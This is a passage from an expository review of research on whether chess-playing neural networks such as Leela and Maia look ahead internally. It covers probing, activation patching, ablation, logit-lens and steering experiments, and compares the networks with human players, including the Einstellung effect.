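| Nowhere, with one-step look-ahead in training | 46.7 |
| To compute training targets | 68.5 |
| To choose moves during training | 66.7 |
| For both of these | 90.3 |
| For both, and in play after training | 100 |

Using search during training raised the median score by 43.6 points, and using it during play added another 9.7. Playing better moves during training helped about as much as having better targets, because the network then learned from the situations that good play leads to.

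Searching during play made little difference in most tasks, but it was crucial in 9 × 9 Go and in a task of swinging a jointed pendulum upright. Go is the most similar to chess of the eight tasks, and its result agrees with the large gaps in the chess and Go tournaments. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that many popular test tasks don't require much reasoning.

They also found that in Sokoban, choosing the move with the highest value (a one-ply search) worked much worse than following the policy network, whereas in chess it consistently worked better. They attribute the Sokoban result to unreliable value estimates for moves that the policy network would rarely make.

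The searches that supply the training targets don't have to be deep. Even in Go, networks trained on searches of only two steps played reasonably well. Each search ends in value estimates that reflect earlier training, so information about distant consequences can reach the network over many rounds of training. A network might therefore judge a long line correctly even if no single search in its training followed that line to the end.

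### What a rating leaves open

A network that plays well in a single forward pass may have stored good moves for familiar patterns, learned general rules for judging positions, or learned to work out future moves internally. It could also combine these, and any mixture could result in the same rating.

Ruoss and colleagues' largest network cannot have memorized most of its puzzle positions whole, but it may have stored patterns that recur in thousands of different positions, such as the queen sacrifice on g8. The network's evaluations resemble Stockfish's, but this does not establish Ruoss and colleagues' inference that it learned an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based method, because different calculations can give the same evaluation. A calculation based on king safety and one that follows the attack move by move can both give a 75 per cent chance of winning.

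Their tests of network depth are no more conclusive. Performance improved up to about 16 layers and then stopped improving. This would fit an internal search that needs a certain number of steps, but general rules can also need many layers. The researchers kept the number of parameters fixed, so deeper networks had narrower layers, which could explain why further depth did not help.

A network's errors are also consistent with either lookahead or pattern recognition. Miłosz and colleagues found that the new Leela policy network solved 99.9 per cent of mates in one, 98.8 per cent of mates in two, 92.6 per cent of mates in three, 77.2 per cent of mates in four and 58.0 per cent of mates in five. This decline is only partly due to longer puzzles requiring more correct moves. If the last four moves of a mate in five are as hard as an ordinary mate in four, the network finds the first move about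 75 per cent of the time (58.0 / 77.2), far less often than it finds a mate in one. A network that looks ahead internally but not very far would show this decline, but so would one that recognizes mating patterns, because longer mates are more varied and their patterns harder to learn.

A single position can make a network seem to look ahead less or more than it does. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, describe a position in which a network gave 28.8 per cent to a queen move that was immediate checkmate and 35.8 per cent to a pawn capture. The network may have detected the mate but given more weight to something else, so the example does not show that it fails to look even one ply ahead. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) gives an opposite example under the label "long-term planning", in which a Leela network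 found a famous long king walk from a game by the English grandmaster Nigel Short. The network could have foreseen the walk or learned that a king is safe to advance in positions of that kind.

Researchers can narrow the possibilities by testing a network on unusual positions, where familiar patterns suggest the wrong move. They can also examine its calculation directly. Jenner and colleagues looked for traces of later moves, and Sandmann and colleagues measured how well the network would play if it stopped after each layer.

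## Measurements inside chess networks

Researchers can read every intermediate number in a network's calculation. They can also change some of these numbers, let the calculation finish, and see whether the network outputs the same move.

Jenner and colleagues studied a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Where a language model processes a text as a sequence of words or parts of words, this network processes a chess position as 64 squares. For each square it keeps a list of 768 numbers, called activations, which every layer updates in two steps. The attention step passes information between squares, and the feed-forward step recalculates each square's numbers separately. Each layer has 24 attention heads, and each head uses a 64 × 64 table of weights (4,096 in all) that set how much information each square takes from every square.

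The network's final score for a move depends only on the activations of two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. If a later move influences the choice of the first move, information about the later move has to reach one of those two squares, and researchers can try to detect it on the way.

### Probes and human chess concepts

A probe is a small model, trained separately from the network, that predicts some fact from the network's activations. To test for king safety, for example, researchers would record the activations for thousands of positions, label each position by how safe the king is, and train the probe to predict the label. If the probe succeeds on new positions, the activations contain the information in a form that is easy to extract.

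In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) probed AlphaZero's network for a broad range of human chess concepts and charted when in training and where in the network they appeared. AlphaZero acquired these concepts by playing itself, without being taught them, which supports the comparison with human players, at least for what the network represents. But a network can contain information that has no effect on its moves, and a concept like king safety can describe the present position without referring to any particular future move. Testing for look-ahead requires looking for representations of future moves in the network, then altering them to see whether its choice of move changes.

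### Choosing the puzzles

Jenner and colleagues did not expect Leela's network to look ahead in every position, since even people judge many positions without calculating. They therefore looked for positions where simple rules would probably fail. They started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with one winning move and a known best line of at least three plies, and filtered them with the help of a much weaker network with only 390,000 parameters. A puzzle stayed in the set if it met three conditions:

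- The weak network gave no more than 10 per cent to any of the moves the solver has to find.
- Leela's network gave at least 50 per cent to each of them.
- The weak network gave at least 50 per cent to the opponent's reply, which meant that the reply was fairly obvious.

About 22,500 puzzles, or one in 40, passed. In 83 per cent of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the solver has sacrificed a piece there. The share in the original collection was 47 per cent. The results therefore apply mainly to sacrifices that the network gets right. The effects were generally weaker in the other 17 per cent.

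### Replacing the activations of one square

Activation patching tests whether a network uses a piece of information. Researchers run the network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered position. They then run it on the puzzle again, but replace the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered position. If the probability of the correct move falls, the original activations contained information the network used to find that move.

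Jenner and colleagues altered positions by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept only alterations that cut the probability Leela gave the right move to below 10 per cent while hardly affecting the weak network. These alterations spoil the winning move for a reason that the weak network misses.

In the earlier example where White gives up a knight on g6 so that a rook can mate on h4, patching h6 had the most effect in the early layers, because the researchers had altered that square. In the middle layers the most important square was h4, the empty square that the rook reaches on the third ply. In the late layers it was g6, where the knight moves on the first ply.

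The same sequence appeared on average across the puzzles. The researchers measured the effect in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the right move. Replacing the activations of the third ply's landing square in layer 10 reduced the log odds by 1.88 ± 0.04, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. For comparison, they also measured the effects of the other 61 squares, leaving out the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third plies. The largest of these effects in each puzzle averaged 0.55 ± 0.01, enough to lower 50 per cent to 37 per cent.

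The landing square of the opponent's reply was not comparably important, even when it was a separate square. An ordinary tree search has to go through the reply to get from the first move to the third. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the replies in these puzzles may be too obvious to matter, or that hiding the opponent's best reply does not make the first move look any worse.

### Following the information between squares

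Ablation removes part of a network's calculation, usually by setting it to zero. Before using ablation, Jenner and colleagues patched the attention heads one at a time and found that one, L12H12, mattered far more than any other. In 29.8 per cent of puzzles, the largest of its 4,096 weights carried information from the landing square of the third ply to that of the first. In the knight sacrifice, this weight carries information from h4 to g6.

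They then set only that weight to zero. In more than 10 per cent of puzzles, this reduced the log odds of the right move by over 1.5, enough to lower its probability from 50 per cent to 18 per cent. Removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. Such a large effect from one weight is striking because the network has about 1.5 million of them. But the effect was smaller than 1.5 in most puzzles, so this head can be only one of several routes to the right move.

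Another experiment concerned what happens after the third ply. Many of the network's heads connect squares in the way a particular piece moves, and the researchers identified 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. When the third ply was a rook move, they blocked information from leaving the rook's landing square through the rook heads, except to the square the rook came from. The network could still represent the rook move, but the block made it harder for the network to compute what the rook would attack from its new square. In puzzles with longer solutions, this reduced the log odds of the right first move by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking information from leaving a random square, had little effect.

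The third line of evidence came from a probe that tried to name the third ply's landing square. It gave each square *y* the score

score(y) = h(y)ᵀ·Uᵀ·V·h(t) + c

where h(y) is the list of activations for that square, h(t) is the list for the square where the first move lands, and U, V and c are learned. The highest score is the probe's guess. After layer 12, it was right in 92 ± 1 per cent of the puzzles kept aside for testing. The same kind of probe reached only 15 ± 2 per cent on a network with random parameters, so the probe was not solving the puzzles by itself.

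These three results support one another. The probe shows that the information is present, patching shows that the choice of the first move depends on it, and the ablations show part of the route the information takes through the network. The results don't fully explain the calculation, as Jenner and colleagues acknowledge.

### Longer lines and second choices

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) applied the same methods to the same network in longer puzzles. Patching the landing square of the fifth ply also affected the first move in most types of puzzle. For the seventh ply, the effect was small in a set of about 2,200 puzzles, and a probe did only slightly better than on a random network. Cruz concludes that the network considers moves up to seven plies ahead. The evidence for five plies is good, but these methods can barely detect an effect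 at seven.

The effects depended heavily on which squares the moves landed on. A later move had the strongest influence when the opponent had just captured on the square of the solver's previous move and the solver then moved somewhere else. The influence was weaker when all three moves landed on different squares, and weakest when the solver recaptured on the square where the opponent had just landed. This order held for the third and fifth plies, and roughly for the seventh. L12H12 also carried information from the fifth and seventh plies back to the first in some of these patterns. It mattered more in puzzles that ended in checkmate, while a neighbouring head, L12H17, mattered more in the others.

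Probes could also recover the opponent's replies on the second and fourth plies, although patching the reply squares again had no strong direct effect. So the network represents the replies, but it is unclear what it does with them.

These experiments all follow only the winning line, whereas a search compares several lines. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares lines. Cruz began to test this by looking for puzzles in which the network gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30 per cent. Each first move also had to have a clear reply and follow-up, and the two first moves and two follow-ups had to land on four different squares. Out of about four million puzzles, 609 qualified.

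In these positions, patching the square where one line's follow-up move lands often made the network more likely to choose the other line's first move. If White can begin with a knight move or a bishop move, for example, patching the landing square of White's second move in the knight line tends to make the network favour the bishop move. The network's preference for each first move therefore seems to depend on that move's own continuation. Cruz's samples are small, with 36 to 111 puzzles in each group.

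This result is not enough to show that the network searches. A policy network's probabilities must add up to 1, so lowering the score of one leading move raises the probability of the other, even if the two lines don't affect each other inside the network. L12H12 seemed to pass information back along each line but not between them. The network may score two short lines side by side and select the higher score only in the final step of its output. That could be called a very narrow search, but the experiment did not test whether the network ever follows a line, finds that it fails and turns to another, as Monte Carlo tree search does and de Groot's players did.

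### Playing from an unfinished calculation

The logit lens shows which move a network would choose if its calculation ended early. It feeds the activations after some layer directly into the part that normally produces the final probabilities. Sandmann and colleagues had to adapt the method because every layer of Leela's network also rescales the activations. They set the contributions of all later layers to zero but kept the rescaling.

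The researchers numbered the layers from 0 to 14 and held a tournament between the resulting players, each of which always chose its most probable move.

| Calculation stops after | Rating |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
| Layer 14 (the complete network) | 2268 |

The network's playing strength rises quickly up to layer 5 and hardly at all over the next five layers. The last three layers then add 1,151 points, more than half of the total. Through the middle layers, the network's ranking of the legal moves has almost no correlation with its final ranking, so it doesn't pick out a good move early and then gradually favor it more strongly.

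The middle layers may still be useful even though the rating stays flat across them, because the logit lens detects only information that has already reached the squares from which the network scores a move. In the knight sacrifice, what the middle layers store on h4 cannot raise the score of the knight's move to g6 until a later step carries it to g6. L12H12 does this in layer 12, where the rating also begins to rise steeply. However, many other parts of the network change the activations in the same layers.

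Sandmann and colleagues tracked this puzzle through the network's layers. After layer 4, the favourite was a rook move that attacks the Black queen, at 69 per cent. The knight sacrifice first took the lead after layer 9, with only 15 per cent. It rose to 53 per cent after layer 12, fell to 33 after layer 13 and finished at 71. Preferences shifted similarly in other puzzles, often starting with captures and checks and reaching the sacrifice only near the end.

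### Puzzles solved midway and then lost

In some puzzles, the network ranks the correct move first after an intermediate layer but not in its final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. To find them, they applied Jenner and colleagues' filters and also required the complete network to give more than 50 per cent probability to each of the solver's later moves once the earlier moves had been played. This left 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solved under the same filters.

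The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. About three-quarters of the correct first moves give check and about as many are captures, yet the network's final choice was a quiet move in 68.3 per cent of cases.

One of them shows how this happens. White has a king on g1, a queen on f2 and a rook on g3, and Black's queen is on h4. The rook stands on the diagonal between the two queens. White wins by capturing on g7 with the rook, which gives check and opens the diagonal. Black has to respond to the check and takes the rook, and White's queen then takes Black's queen. The table gives the probabilities of three moves, in per cent.

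| After layer | Rook takes g7 | Queen takes a7 | King to f1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.0 | 27.2 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 64.6 | 29.9 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 82.7 | 14.9 | 0.3 |
| 12 | 80.7 | 8.1 | 6.2 |
| 13 | 50.8 | 2.2 | 30.4 |
| 14 (output) | 31.6 | 0.3 | 53.0 |

The network plays the king to f1, a quiet move that loses. Yet its value output, which estimates the chance of winning, is 99.5 per cent for the position after the rook's sacrificial capture and 0.9 per cent for the position after the king move. A program that tried every legal move and compared the values would have won. In 97.0 per cent of forgotten puzzles, the value output was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move the network chose.

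In the first row of the table, however, the rook's capture already had 53 per cent after layer 0, long before the layers where Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead. Almost any crude rule for choosing moves would favour a capture that also gives check. An intermediate layer can therefore reach the right answer through such a rule, so "solved midway" does not by itself mean that the network worked out the line.

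Sandmann and colleagues checked for this by repeating the earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third ply's landing square again had an unusually large effect in the middle and later layers, though somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles. A probe predicted the third ply with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for solved puzzles. In one forgotten mate in two, the probability of the correct move fell from 88 per cent after layer 12 to 5.8 per cent in the output. Cutting the single weight in L12H12 lowered it further, to 1.0 per cent, so the remaining probability still depended on the later move.

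Look-ahead is thus present in these puzzles as a group and still affects the output. It is less clear how often look-ahead was the reason the right move ranked first earlier. The researchers tested this on the forgotten puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the right move still ranked first after layer 13. Cutting the weight in L12H12 made that move lose first place in 29.9 per cent of them. In the rest, either other routes carried the same information or simpler considerations were enough to keep the move first.

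### A late preference for safe moves

To find out what the late layers were changing, Sandmann and colleagues used handwritten evaluation terms from an old version of Stockfish, which measure things like the safety of a king. For each term c and each layer, they calculated the average change that the layer's favoured moves would bring about:

Δc = Σₘ π(m)·[c(position after m) − c(position before m)]

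Here π(m) is the probability the layer gives to move *m*. Early and middle layers favoured moves that created threats and exposed the enemy king. Later layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

This is only a correlation, so the researchers tried to reverse the shift. They used a method called steering, adding a fixed pattern of numbers to the activations to reduce a given term's influence on the network. Steering worked best after layer 13, with the term for the opponent's threats. The researchers had calculated the pattern from ordinary positions and chosen its strength using a separate set of 10,000 puzzles. It recovered 71.7 per cent of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, while random patterns did far worse.

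The result is strong evidence that caution in the last layers contributes to these failures, but steering does more than recover solutions that earlier layers had found. On the 10,000 general puzzles, the steered network solved 519 that it had failed without steering and failed 129 that it had solved, which raised the share solved from 88.6 to about 92.4 per cent. Steering recovered 62.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, but it also solved 34.4 per cent of those that no layer had ever solved. Puzzles reward forcing moves, so making a network bolder should help with both kinds. The higher rate for forgotten puzzles is what one would expect if the network had already partly solved them.

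The network's bias toward safe moves is partly useful. Layer 14, where the final choice often goes wrong, also adds about 600 rating points in games. Most sacrifices in ordinary games lose, so a network that has to use the same parameters for every position benefits from rating them low. This fits the earlier finding that training on puzzles alone made a Leela network weaker in games.

Sandmann and colleagues checked whether the network had been trained to make these mistakes by running Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles to see what targets it would have supplied. On average the search gave 93.1 per cent of its trials to the correct move, and that move came first in 99.4 per cent of the puzzles. The targets would have been right, so the fault lies in how the network generalizes from the positions it did learn from, which is a clear case of the amortization gap. With enough search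 during play, the full engine also found the right move, but it needed more search than it would have with the probabilities from layer 13.

### Sparse features and parallel paths

Patching and ablation work best when researchers already have a guess about where to look. Lin and colleagues used a method that doesn't require one. They trained a substitute for each attention and feed-forward step that imitates the original using a large dictionary of features. Only a few features are active at a time, which tends to make each one easier to interpret. Three chess players rated, from 1 to 5, how consistently features responded to the same thing. Features from the two kinds of substitute averaged 4.15 and 3.73, while the network's own feed-forward neurons averaged 2.05.

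Many features correspond to simple facts about the board. One is active on squares that the player's own knight can reach. Another marks enemy pieces that a pawn can capture, and it was correct 97 per cent of the time. The researchers suppressed features one at a time, which showed them which features influenced a given move and which influenced one another. They used a newer Leela network than the one in the earlier studies, so their results don't directly explain the forgotten puzzles.

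For each position, Lin and colleagues listed the 100 features that most influenced each of the network's top two moves. On average, the two lists shared about 13 features, or 7.05 per cent of all the distinct features on them. This overlap fell to 1.63 per cent when the network strongly preferred one move. Features on the same list also influenced one another much more than features on different lists. Lin and colleagues describe this as parallel reasoning about candidate moves.

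That fits Cruz's finding that two lines can exist side by side, but it is weaker evidence for look-ahead. The network scores each move from its starting and ending squares, so different moves would tend to depend on different features even if the network judged each by simple rules. Moves by the same piece share a starting square, and their features did overlap more, at 13.7 per cent.

The method reveals more in the position where the network gave an immediate checkmate a probability of only 28.8 per cent. The White queen on h3 can capture a pawn on h7 and give mate, because a White bishop on d3 protects the queen and the Black rook on f7 does not guard h7. The features show that the network represented both facts. When the researchers blocked the features that carry the bishop's influence from d3 to h7, the probability of the mate fell to 23.4 per cent, and a stronger intervention on the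 same features reduced it to 0.7 per cent. When they copied the feature for the rook's protection onto h7, as if the rook guarded it, the probability fell to 9.3 per cent.

A White pawn on g2, which has nothing to do with the mate, held the network back. Removing it raised the probability of the mate to 91.7 per cent, and suppressing the feature that detects the pawn had almost the same effect. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the network giving too much weight to defence. They argue that with the pawn there, the network treats the queen on h3 as protected and is less likely to play the mate. They tested part of this explanation by suppressing a feature connected with queen exchanges, but this raised the mate's probability by only 3.6 percentage points, compared with 63 when the pawn was removed. The explanation is therefore still incomplete, although the pawn's influence is well established.

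### Are these just rules of thumb?

A network could also play well without looking ahead, by combining a very large number of rules of thumb about the current position. One rule might favour a knight move that attacks two pieces at once, based only on where the pieces stand. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models do arithmetic this way, using a collection of heuristics rather than a general method.

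Much of what researchers have found inside Leela's networks fits this description. The early layers favour captures and checks, the last layers favour safety, and many of the sparse features simply represent which piece attacks which square. The mechanism that Jenner and colleagues found works well in some patterns of moves and hardly at all in others. A general procedure for looking ahead should not depend on whether the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move.

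Patching can't rule out stored patterns either. A network might have learned the knight sacrifice as a single pattern, with a knight able to check on g6, a pawn that must capture it, and a rook that can reach an open file at h4. Because h4 is part of that pattern, disturbing it would spoil the match even if the network didn't represent the rook's move as happening later. Cruz acknowledges that these experiments can't settle whether the network is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching.

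Other results are harder to explain with separate rules. L12H12 carries information from a later landing square to the first one in thousands of puzzles, with different pieces on different squares, and it does this for both the third and fifth plies. One would not expect a store of unrelated patterns to share this mechanism. When the later move is a rook move, the rook heads matter and heads for other pieces do not, as one would expect if the network were computing what the rook will do on its new square. The alterations used for patching also barely changed the weak network's output, so any rule that explains the results must be subtler than those a small network learns.

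Research on the puzzle game Sokoban shows that networks can learn to plan without a built-in search. Thomas Bush and colleagues in 2025, and Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues in 2026, identified planning inside networks that solve these puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues count both among the studies showing that such internal mechanisms affect a network's behavior. Taufeeque and colleagues' network is recurrent, meaning it runs the same layers repeatedly. Leela's networks run each layer only once, so they have much less room to extend a plan.

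Leela's policy network seems most likely to combine a fairly general way of letting a later move influence the first one, which works in certain kinds of tactical position, with many rules about the present board. A better test would use positions where the two lead to different moves. Cruz suggests changing the rules of chess slightly. If the rook in the knight sacrifice could no longer move to h4, a network that represents the rook's move should give the sacrifice a lower probability once it has learned the new rule, even if it has never seen that sacrifice fail. A network that had stored the whole arrangement would need to unlearn it separately.

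### The claim that fast judgment does no look-ahead

Leela's policy network looks ahead even without search, at least in difficult tactical puzzles that it solves. A later move affects its choice of the first one, which is enough to count as look-ahead. This contradicts Anthony and colleagues' assumption that a network playing without search does not look ahead. The evidence that Leela's network compares alternatives or follows a line step by step is much weaker.

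The finding has not been extended to chess as a whole. The researchers picked puzzles where look-ahead seemed likely, and most positions in a game are quieter. Anthony and colleagues may also have been right about their Hex network, which none of these experiments examined.

A Leela chess network looks ahead within a single forward pass, so describing it as "only intuition" wrongly suggests that it takes no account of what happens next. But it doesn't always play a winning line that it represents, and in thousands of puzzles it plays a safe move instead. Both findings matter equally for predicting what the network will do. The look-ahead also fades out at around seven plies, and adding even a short search makes the network much stronger, so a single forward pass is no substitute for a real search.

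## Direct comparisons of people and networks

Leela's networks learned from search, so they need not choose moves the way a person does. Other networks are trained on human games to choose the move a person would. If they can do this accurately in a single forward pass, that might suggest people mostly choose their moves without looking ahead.

### Networks that imitate players

Reid McIlroy-Young and colleagues introduced the first of these networks, Maia, in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020). Maia's design is based on AlphaZero's, but it is trained to predict the move a person played instead of the results of a search. The team trained nine versions, each on Lichess games from a different rating band between 1100 and 1900. The moves Maia learns to predict include mistakes, so a perfect imitation of a weak player would blunder as often as that player does.

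Researchers usually score such a network by the share of positions in which its most probable move is the one the person chose. The table gives this share for 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games. The test comes from *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) and leaves out the first five moves of each game and any moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock.

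| Network | Parameters | Moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Maia (nine networks) | 92 million | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | 53.7% |
| Allie | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, smallest version | 5 million | 55.4% |
| Maia-3, largest version | 79 million | 57.1% |

Maia-2 combines the nine networks into one that takes the players' ratings as an input. GPT-3.5 is a general language model. Zhang and colleagues' Allie processes a game as a list of moves, much as a language model processes text. Monroe and colleagues' Maia-3 uses the same design as their Leela network.

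Guessing at random among 35 legal moves would be right about 3 per cent of the time, so all these networks do well. None could reach 100 per cent, because players of equal strength often choose different moves. If 60 per cent of them play one move in a given position and 40 per cent play another, the best possible prediction is right 60 per cent of the time.

Maia-3 also receives the seven previous positions, which improved its predictions substantially. How a position arose rarely affects the best move, but it does affect the moves people play. Monroe and colleagues suggest that players form plans and reveal their weaknesses as a game goes on. Someone who worked out a plan three moves ago may now play its next step immediately, and the network can then use the earlier positions to predict a move that the player had already thought out.

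### Does predicting a move show how the person found it?

Records of human games don't show whether a player recognized a move or calculated it. A network that learns from millions of these moves stores the results of the players' thinking, including their calculation. This is also amortized search, but with people doing the searching. *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess* (2025) also notes that Maia does not explicitly model the thinking behind a decision.

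Allie gives more direct evidence, because it also predicts how long the player will think. Its predictions correlated with the real times at 0.70. In one forward pass, it can therefore predict both that a player will think for a long time and which move they will then play.

Game results suggest that calculation noticeably affects what people play, even though adding search to Allie raised its accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues had versions of Allie and Maia play 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people on Lichess. Without search, both roughly matched opponents rated below 2100, but against players above 2400, Allie scored 11.1 per cent and Maia 12.5 per cent. By the rating formula, 11.1 per cent corresponds to a deficit of about 360 points.

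With search, Allie performed at a rating of 2528 against players rated about 2500. It averaged only 50 trials a move, using more in positions where it predicted that a person would think longer. Some of the improvement over the version without search came from the way it picked moves, since that version sampled them. But a version without search that always played its most probable move, with its skill setting at 2500, performed at only 2260.

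Playing strength can change a lot when accuracy changes only a little, because a few moves often decide a game. If search changes one move in 40, accuracy changes by at most 2.5 percentage points, but that move may save a queen.

Search helped Allie predict the moves of players rated 2300 and above. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that search is crucial for modelling experts. The result fits the idea that strong players calculate, but anything that improved Allie's moves might also have brought them closer to an expert's.

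The argument from prediction also depends on the assumption that a forward pass involves no look-ahead, and Leela's policy network shows this isn't safe to assume. A network could predict a calculated move partly by representing some of the future moves considered in the calculation.

### Adding the clock

Most of these networks do not receive the player's remaining time as an input. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) trained two networks of 23 million parameters with the Maia-3 design. One received the time limit, both players' remaining time and the time spent on each of the last eight plies, while the other received zeros in place of these values.

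On 1.49 million positions from May 2026, the clock information raised accuracy from 55.46 to 56.19 per cent. It helped most when players had less than 5 per cent of their starting time left (15 seconds in a five-minute game), raising accuracy from 56.61 to 59.05 per cent.

Clock information made a clearer difference to the quality of the moves. Dziwniel and Lu sampled moves from each network and used Stockfish to measure how much worse each move was than the best one. People lost an average of 0.60 pawns per move when they had plenty of time and 1.36 pawns when they had almost none. In severe time trouble, the network with clock information came within about 0.01 pawns of the human average. The network without it made moves that were 0.15 pawns better than people's, so it played too well to imitate them accurately.

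Positions that arise in time trouble may differ from others, so the researchers also kept the positions fixed and changed only the clock information. In positions where players had almost no time left, their blunder rate was 11.6 per cent and the network's was 11.4 per cent. When the researchers gave the network the clock readings of a player with plenty of time, its blunder rate on the same positions fell to 9.0 per cent.

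The network did the same amount of calculation in both cases. It has learned how people's moves get worse when they are short of time, and it reproduces that pattern. Because a fixed forward pass can imitate both hurried and careful play, the network's success doesn't show that careful players did no calculating. The decline in human play suggests that people do something useful with their extra time, although this experiment can't show how much of it is search.

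*Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) reports larger gains for a network of 15.3 million parameters trained on slower games. A version given only the position and the ratings predicted 47.61 per cent of moves. Adding the last 20 moves raised this to 52.85 per cent, and adding the clock and time limit raised it to 55.23 per cent. The improvements were similar in all 11 rating groups.

Kumar S concludes that earlier networks were held back mainly by treating each position in isolation. That seems too strong, because Maia-2 also ignores earlier moves and its developers reported 53.25 per cent, well above Otter's position-only version. The combined gain from history and the clock was also unusually large in the first ten plies, at 12.6 percentage points, even though the position alone reveals most of what has happened that early in a game. Part of the gain may come from making up for a weak starting version.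 Dziwniel and Lu's smaller figure is a better guide to what the clock adds, because both of their networks received the recent positions and had the same training.

Otter's most probable move is usually sensible even when the player blundered. This is compatible with the accurate blunder rates that Dziwniel and Lu found. Suppose players blunder 10 per cent of the time in some position, and their blunders are spread evenly over ten moves. A network that gives each of these moves a probability of 1 per cent will blunder at the right rate when it samples its moves, but none of them will be its most probable move.

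### Raising the skill setting of Maia-3

Maia-3 takes a rating as an input, so the same network can imitate stronger or weaker players without retraining. In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) raised this rating from 700 to 2500 in steps of 100 and measured where in the network the calculation took place.

The version Litman studied has eight layers, numbered 0 to 7, with 16 attention heads each. At every rating, Litman removed the heads one at a time and recorded how much the score of a chosen move changed. The average depth of the calculation is then

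D = Σ l·m(l) / Σ m(l)

where l is the number of a layer and m(l) is the total size of the changes from removing its heads. Suppose that only layers 2 and 6 matter and that each has a total effect of 1. The average depth is 4. If the effect of layer 6 grows to 3, the average becomes (2 × 1 + 6 × 3) / 4 = 5, although layer 2 matters as much as before.

Litman began with forks, moves that attack the king and queen at once. Between the lowest and highest ratings, the average depth increased by 0.52 layers for pawn and rook forks, 0.55 for bishop forks and 0.88 for knight forks. The average depth rose at each of the 18 steps for all four pieces. For knight forks, more than half of the increase came between ratings of 700 and 1100.

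One head in layer 2 contributed about the same amount at every rating. Two others, one in layer 5 and one in layer 7, became four to eight times as important for knight forks as the rating rose, and together accounted for 30 per cent of the total effect at 2500. The head in layer 5 seems to connect valuable pieces with squares from which a knight could fork them. Litman tentatively suggests that, as the rating rises, the network keeps using a simple calculation in an early layer and adds more specialized ones in later layers.

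Litman compares this shift with the finding that people plan further ahead as they gain experience. But a layer is a step of calculation, while a ply is a move in the game, so the extra depth need not mean extra look-ahead. Several layers may work on one ply, for example by finding which pieces are under attack, then which have a defender, and then whether a capture would win anything. One layer can also handle information about several plies. In Leela's network, a single head carried information about both the third and fifth plies back to the first. Maia-3 runs all eight layers at every rating, so a higher setting changes how it uses them but doesn't add steps.

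Litman's results on puzzles also count against interpreting layers as plies. For each puzzle, Litman compared the shifts for the winning move and the network's best alternative. The winning move shifted further by 0.15 layers in mates in one, 0.10 in mates in two and 0.12 in mates in three, and these differences were within the margin of error. Sacrifices showed almost no extra shift. If the network were looking further ahead at higher ratings, mates in three, which are five plies long, should have shifted more than mates in one.

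The shift also appeared for quiet moves and blunders. Moves that left a piece to be captured shifted by 0.21 to 0.32 layers, even though the network became less likely to choose them. Looking one ply further is enough to see why such a move is bad.

According to Litman, the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths pointed out a reason to expect the opposite result. A more skilled network might detect forks earlier so that later layers could use them. Since greater skill could plausibly go with either earlier or later calculation, the direction of the shift is weak evidence that the network improves the way people do.

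### When a familiar idea hides a better one

Psychologists have tested what happens when a strong player's first idea is good but not the best. In *Inflexibility of Experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet used a position with two ways to force checkmate. One took five moves and ended with a kind of queen sacrifice that every strong player knows, the same kind as in the example on g8. The other took three moves but was less familiar. The researchers gave the players unlimited time and asked them for the shortest win.

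Players who missed the shorter mate then saw the position again with one bishop on a different square, so the familiar mate was impossible. A group of weaker players saw only this second version. The table shows the percentage who found the shorter mate.

| Group | Both mates possible | Only the shorter mate possible |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 100 | – |
| International masters | 50 | 100 |
| Masters | 18 | 100 |
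| Candidate masters | 0 | 100 |
| Class A players | – | 63 |
| Class B players | – | 13 |
| Class C players | – | 0 |

With the familiar mate on the board, masters did about as well as class B players did without it. The familiar mate lowered performance by a similar amount at other levels, about three standard deviations of skill, or 600 rating points. Twelve experts who saw both solutions did not expect this. One said, "You'll have to find a harder problem than this," and the group predicted that 59 per cent of candidate masters would find the shorter solution.

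All the grandmasters found the shorter mate, but the groups were small. A statistical model fitted to all the strong players gave a typical grandmaster a 64 per cent chance of finding it. Like the other players, the grandmasters noticed the familiar mate first, and they found the shorter one after a median of seven more seconds. The players who missed it spent eight or nine seconds looking before they gave up, so the grandmasters weren't simply more persistent.

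Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet tracked the eye movements of another group of candidate masters for *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*. The players said they were searching for a shorter solution, but they kept looking at the squares that mattered for the familiar one. Their first idea was still directing their attention while they believed they were considering alternatives.

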